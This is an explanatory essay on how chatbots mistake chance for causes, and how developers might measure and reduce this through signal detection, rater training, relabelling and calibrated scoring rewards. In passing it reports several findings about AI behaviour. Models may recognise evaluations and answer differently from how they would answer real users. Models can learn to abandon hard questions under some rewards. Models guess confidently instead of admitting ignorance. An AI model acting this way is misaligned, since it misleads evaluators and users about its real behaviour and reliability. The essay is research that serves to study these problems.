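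A model's answers should be scored on two separate qualities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well it distinguishes real causes from chance. Bias, written c, is how readily it names a cause in general. Signal detection theory calculates both from the hit rate H, the share of planted causes for which the model names a cause, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of null items for which it does so:

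d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative c means that a model leans towards finding causes. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| Model | Names a cause when there is one | Names a cause on null items | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
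| B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | +1.06 |

Model C misses 80% of real causes and is the worst of the three at telling them from chance, but it would rank first if the test used only null items.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. Dong and colleagues found that two models had nearly the same accuracy on a test of when to use a tool (0.65 and 0.64), although one rarely used the tool and the other used it on most examples. The models were about equally good at telling examples that needed the tool from those that didn't, so the first should have used it more often and the second less.

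If preference training makes a model favor causal stories, its bias should change more than its sensitivity. Suppose B kept its sensitivity of 1.37 but had A's bias. It would then name a cause for 93% of items with planted causes and 53% of null items. Because it would find more real causes than before, the change would look like an improvement on a test without null items.

Bias is also easier to measure. With 300 items of each kind, the gap in bias between A and B would be about 11 times its standard error, while the gap in sensitivity would be only about twice its own.

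The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for planted causes and null items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this was false for every model it tested on another task, judging whether answers were correct. It measured the imbalance with a slope, which would be 1 if the assumption held and was 0.52 to 0.63 for models trained to follow instructions. With a slope of 0.6, a model with B's results could become more likely to name causes without getting worse at telling causes from chance. Its results could then move to about 88% and 60%, almost the same as A's, and the formula would wrongly show a large loss of sensitivity.

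Researchers can check for this by measuring how strongly a model prefers one answer, using the probabilities it assigns to the matched pair. They can then calculate how often it prefers the cause more strongly on a randomly chosen item with a planted cause than on a randomly chosen null item. This method works even when a model always gives the same answer. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 comparisons with a plain prompt, the model gave one answer to more than 95% of the texts, but the strength of its preference still varied from text to text.

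A bias of zero is ideal only if half the events have causes and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If only 10% of lucky-looking funds have a skilled manager, a model with B's sensitivity should have a bias of about +1.6. The prompt should therefore state how common real causes are, and that figure should be different in some runs. Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which should have raised the models' log odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The log odds moved by less than that in the earliest versions and by more in most of the fully trained ones.

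### What could distort the results

When models write their own answers, someone has to decide which ones name a cause. Another model can judge them cheaply, but it may share the bias. Ishikawa and colleagues' judge agreed with the researchers on 17 of 21 trial answers, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. It would be safer to have the judge report only whether an answer names a cause, since the simulation already determines whether there was one. People should check several hundred of its verdicts. Researchers should count "I can't tell from these figures" as a separate category instead of discarding noncommittal answers, as Mai and colleagues did.

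Short random series make poor null items because many rules fit them. One of Ishikawa and colleagues' random series was 86, 24, 59, 48, 32. OpenAI's o3 correctly pointed out that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time, and that the fourth is 24 more than the second. Any five numbers also fit some polynomial. Padmanabhan and colleagues' lists of one to four numbers typically fitted two to six of the rules the researchers considered. A fairer test would use longer series and require a rule that also predicts numbers the model hasn't seen.

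A model's preference for a particular word or answer position can look like a preference for causes. The first version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages AI-written when the two options were in one order and none when the order was reversed. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using a tool would be a mistake, and found that the apparent caution of four out of 16 models was mostly a tendency to answer "No". Researchers should swap the order of the answers and ask both "Was there a cause?" and "Was this just chance?".

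Models may also recognise that they are being tested and answer more carefully than they would for a user. Laubrock cites research by Heidari and colleagues in which a model represented whether it was being evaluated before any tuning, and more strongly after learning from example answers. A difference between two versions of a model could therefore partly reflect how well each recognises a test. Tables of coin tosses and invented patients look like psychology experiments, so at least some items should read like messages from a shop owner or a football fan, each in a separate conversation.

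Researchers could also get the result they want by trying enough wordings. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how a team might keep rewording its instructions to a model until an effect becomes significant, and report only that version. Even careful researchers face this risk, because results can depend on the wording. Laubrock compared models before and after training in 18 combinations of model and text type, using three wordings, and sensitivity fell under all three in only eight combinations. Researchers should publish their questions, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting any answers, and report the results for every wording.

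## How to reduce the tendency without hiding real causes

Useful remedies have to help a chatbot use evidence to tell causes from chance. Training it to answer "luck" every time would stop it from inventing causes, but would only change its bias without making it any better at telling the two apart. Developers could try to improve its use of evidence through the raters, the data, the reward or the written rules for the model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on matched causal and chance answers, so the evidence for them is indirect.

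### Teaching raters to ask about the comparison

Psychologists have taught teenagers to resist causal illusions in a single lesson of about 80 minutes. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (2013), Barberia, Blanco and colleagues attached a small piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist, said that it improved physical and mental performance, and had the students solve mazes while wearing it. Then they explained that nobody can tell whether a product works without knowing what happens when people don't use it. After the students had discussed what was wrong with the maze test, the researchers admitted the trick.

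The students also did the contingency task, deciding which of 40 invented patients should get a drug. They tested one useless drug and one that worked. Half did this before the lesson, as a comparison group, and half did it afterwards.

| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Students tested before the lesson | Students tested after it |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drug (75% recover with or without it) | 61.7 | 30.6 |
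| Effective drug (75% recover with it, 12.5% without) | 70.3 | 71.8 |

The lesson halved the illusion and didn't make students doubt the drug that worked. However, the analysis included only 60 students, all of whom had signed up for a technology summer camp.

In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) repeated the lesson with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, using a metal ring. About 90% of the pupils in the trained group at first thought the ring worked at least a little. Judging from the published test statistics, a randomly chosen untrained pupil would rate the useless drug higher than a randomly chosen trained pupil would about 74% of the time (counting ties as half). For the effective drug, the figure was close to 50%. Six months later, on a new task about injecting aliens, the figure for the useless treatment was still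 63%.

There are some signs that this would work for raters. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (2024) reports that a version for undergraduates also worked, including in tasks where participants only observed the evidence, as raters do. But about a third of the benefit in the schools came from pupils giving the drug to fewer patients and so seeing more untreated ones, and raters can't choose their evidence that way. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* (2018) also raises the concern that the original lesson and test were too similar to show that students could apply the idea elsewhere.

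A trained rater would at least know to ask how the fund compared with managers who didn't buy neglected companies. Both answers may leave this out, and looking it up takes time. Paying annotators extra for accuracy may not replace the lesson. *Reducing the causal illusion* tested payments for correct judgments and found no conclusive benefit, perhaps because people already believed they were judging the evidence properly.

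For simulated events, developers could tell raters where the data came from. A rater who knows that both checkout pages had the same 10% purchase rate has no reason to believe the story about the shorter form. Raters may still find such stories somewhat persuasive, since people who tossed a fair coin saw skill in lucky guesses. This approach also can't help with questions about real funds, where no one knows the true source of the results.

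### Rating an answer after the outcome

Another option is to show raters what happens after a model gives advice, before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a customer, the customer decides what to buy, and another model simulates whether the purchase meets the customer's needs. The rater judges the advice after seeing the result. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making people too optimistic, but that stops working once the rater knows how the purchase turned out.

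The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight, with a larger model as the rater in both cases. Then 200 people used one of the chatbots to shop for products with a required feature, such as an 8K screen.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
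| Satisfaction after learning it (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, so immediate ratings could not have shown which one gave better advice. An investor could likewise give a high rating to a causal story about a fund, then lose money by following it.

But a fund's later results are mostly luck too, unlike whether a screen has 8K resolution. An unskilled manager has a 50% chance of beating the market in at least three of the next five years, and a rater who saw this would probably think the story had been right. Raters would learn more from the later records of all 34 managers with five straight wins, who can expect to average 2.6 wins in the next five years. The simulation could also wrongly support a story. If the simulating model is biased towards patient managers,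 it will show raters a patient manager who keeps winning.

### Changing the pairs and the labels

Ordinary answer pairs may seldom let raters choose between a causal story and chance, so developers could have the model write one confident answer of each kind. On its own, this could make the problem worse, because if raters prefer the story, more of these pairs will teach the reward model that preference more accurately.

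The labels therefore need correcting too. Movva and colleagues improved a model's safety by relabelling comparisons in which raters had picked harmful answers, and developers could do the same where raters preferred a false story. If raters chose the story in 55% of pairs about null items, relabelling 18% of those choices would reduce the share to 45%. At β = 0.1, that 10-point change would make the trained model tell the story 12% of the time instead of 88%.

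This leverage is also risky, because the reward model might learn from the new labels only to favour the word "luck". The chatbot would then also name real causes just 12% of the time. To prevent this, the data should include equal numbers of random events and events with planted causes, and label the causal answer as better for the latter. The reward model can then predict the labels only by using the figures in the question. Developers should relabel only when they know whether an event was random, which mostly limits them to simulated or shuffled data. If someone relabelled stories about real funds because they sounded too neat, the chatbot would learn that person's scepticism, whether or not it was justified.

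Fein and colleagues' correction to the reward model would be a useful addition because it reduces the penalty for hedging, but it wouldn't teach the model when chance is the right answer.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Instead of rewarding one answer over another, developers can ask the model how likely it is that there was a real cause and score the number. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 if the cause was real and 0 if it wasn't. If the true probability is p, the expected error is

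p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if q equals p. For the fund, where the probability of skill is about 10%:

| Stated probability of skill | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.10 |

Saying with 90% confidence that the manager is skilled scores far worse than giving an honest 10%. But saying 0% scores only 0.01 worse than the honest answer, so this reward protects much less against too much scepticism. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true, is stricter. It gives a forecaster who says 0% an infinite loss if the manager turns out to be skilled.

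Nobody can know for certain whether a real manager was skilled, so the model would need to train on simulated cases or on forecasts that people can check. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on real events, with the negative Brier score as its reward. In one version of their scheme, a missing forecast received an error of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. The model could similarly forecast whether the fund will beat the market next year. The right forecast is about 52%, while someone convinced by the story would say 70%. The expected errors of these two forecasts are 0.25 and 0.28, so the model would need many forecasts to learn the difference.

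*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. On a reading task with some of the evidence missing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the other model. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which still leaves the model badly calibrated.

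When a model picks its own answer, the reward needs to include the correctness term. A model that honestly states its probability p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the correctness term were removed, the average reward would be −p(1 − p), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so it could score perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

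Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models can learn to give up on questions when the reward puts too much weight on calibration. When they trained a small model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy dropped almost to zero. They also tried keeping the correctness reward but doubling the weight on the Brier score. With that reward, an honest answer with probability p of being correct earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative below 50%, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. Its accuracy on the hardest questions of a reading task was 10%, compared with 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. A fixed question such as "How likely is it that the manager was skilled?" avoids this problem because the model can't swap it for an easier one.

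The training algorithm can also make a model overconfident, even when the reward is good. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, has a model answer the same question several times, compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by how much the rewards vary. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division made models highly overconfident about random outcomes, although the scoring rule was proper. Models trained with two other algorithms were well calibrated.

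In the fund example, a model that answers 10% will be too high nine times out of ten and too low once. Under a proper scoring rule, the rare upward push is nine times as strong as each downward push, so they balance. Dividing by the variation makes all the pushes about equally strong, so the nine downward ones outweigh the upward one. The model would end up near 0% and attribute every lucky-looking fund's results to pure luck. Tan and colleagues left out this division.

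A model can also spread its probability over several explanations. Puri, Damani and colleagues (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026) trained models to list three possible answers with a probability for each, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. An answer about the fund could give luck 90% and skill 10%, which would force the model to consider both. On medical cases, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate answers from a model trained to give one (0.77 against 0.65 by the paper's measure). But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. This loss did not occur on the reading task.

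None of these rewards applies to the text around the number. A chatbot could write three paragraphs about the manager's patience, add "probability of skill: 10%" and score well, even though most readers would remember the patience. The text still needs its own reward, which again means relying on raters or a model standing in for them.

### Guessing, not knowing and chance

The tests that developers use to compare models often reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, a model that doesn't know the answer can earn a point only by guessing. OpenAI's summary of this research (2025) includes results from a test of factual knowledge, on which o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22%. Despite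 its slightly higher score, o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on only 26% because it declined to answer about half.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering pays only if the model is more than t confident. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. If graders knew the truth about the fund, the expected scores would be:

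- "Luck": 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6
- "I don't know": 0
- "Skill": 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

The rule discourages the story, but the model can give a better answer than "I don't know", because it knows enough to say that luck is much more likely. Admitting ignorance is a different skill from recognising chance. The Londoner who didn't know why the bombs fell where they did could admit that without realising that the pattern was random.

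Models can differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. By OpenAI's figures, o4-mini guessed on about 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and GPT-5-thinking-mini on about 33%, so developers can evidently make models guess much less. But the test covers factual questions. A model that rarely invents a birthday might still attribute a fund's lucky returns to its manager's patience, because it may not treat that explanation as a guess.

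### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, asks Claude to be calibrated and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which applies to the fund story because every fact in it may be true. A model should not avoid the problem by being vague either, since the document calls deliberately noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice".

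One of Anthropic's examples involves the opposite temptation, to deny a real cause. Someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Telling them it was just bad luck would be comforting but misleading. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done, but suggests pointing out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were to the owner at the time.

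According to OpenAI, its equivalent, the Model Spec, says that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. A model could follow that rule by adding "I'm not sure, but" to the story about patience, which would leave the false cause in place. Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to check whether models follow the Model Spec.

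People can give a model more specific instructions when they use it. Telling models they could answer "random" helped most of them in Ishikawa and colleagues' study. Mai and colleagues used steering to make models more cautious without a written reminder. Telling a model to be accurate protects less, because Costello and colleagues' chatbot could still use true claims to build a persuasive false case.

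### What a good chance answer contains

All of these methods need examples of what the chatbot should say. "It was luck" is correct about the fund but gives the user no way to check it and little reason to believe it. A better answer might be:

> There's about a 90% chance this was luck. Suppose 2% of 1,000 managers are skilled enough to beat the market in 70% of years. About 34 managers will win five years in a row, and only three or four of those will be skilled. You're asking about this fund because it is one of the 34. The manager's patience may be real, but it is evidence of skill only if patient managers do better in general. Five more wins in a row would raise the chance of skill to about 37%. If you think 20% of managers are skilled, instead of 2%, the chance is already 57% after the first five wins.

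The user learns how common skill is, how many other managers had the same opportunity, and what evidence would point to a real cause. The answer should also get better ratings because it opens with a probability about the event instead of a hedge and is as detailed as the story.

The 2% in this example is invented. Inventing a base rate to support "luck" would be as bad as inventing a cause, so a chatbot should take the figure from research on fund managers and say so, or show how the answer changes with different assumptions, as the example's last sentence does.

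The answer also leaves out fraud. Bernard Madoff's investors received steady returns for years because he was making them up. Neither "skill" nor "luck" explains a record that looks too smooth, and a chatbot trained only to choose between the two could overlook fraud.

### When "chance" hides a cause

After the school lesson, pupils still noticed that a drug raised recovery from 12.5% to 75%, but almost anyone could notice an effect that large. Weak causes are easier to miss, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed nearly all of them when Liu told it to apply a strict standard of evidence. Developers should test every remedy on causes that are hard to detect.

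A sceptical model could look accurate while missing real causes, as an example with disease clusters shows. Suppose 10,000 towns would each average three cases of a rare cancer, but pollution in ten of them raises the average to nine. By chance, about 119 of the unpolluted towns would have eight or more cases. About seven of the polluted towns would too. If people from these towns asked a chatbot why they had so many cases, and it always answered "chance", it would be right about 95% of the time but miss every polluted town.

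The Brier score would barely discourage a chatbot from saying 0% when the true probability of a real cause is about 5%, because this adds only 0.003 to the expected error. A logarithmic score would penalize it much more, and developers could also give extra weight to missed causes when the harm is serious. Above all, the chatbot should keep the 5% in its answer, because what people should do depends on it. If missing a polluted water supply is 50 times as bad as running an unnecessary test, testing is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. At 5%, the chatbot could reasonably say that the pattern is probably a coincidence and still recommend testing the water.

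Discrimination can be impossible to detect from a single case. If a firm promotes 30% of its men and 20% of equally good women, a woman who asks why she was passed over has almost no evidence of bias from her own case, since 70% of the men were passed over too. But among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. If a chatbot told each of the 800 women who missed out that it was probably bad luck, perhaps none of them would ask for the figures that would reveal the gap. The chatbot should tell each woman that one decision can't settle the question, but that the promotion rates for men and women with similar records could.
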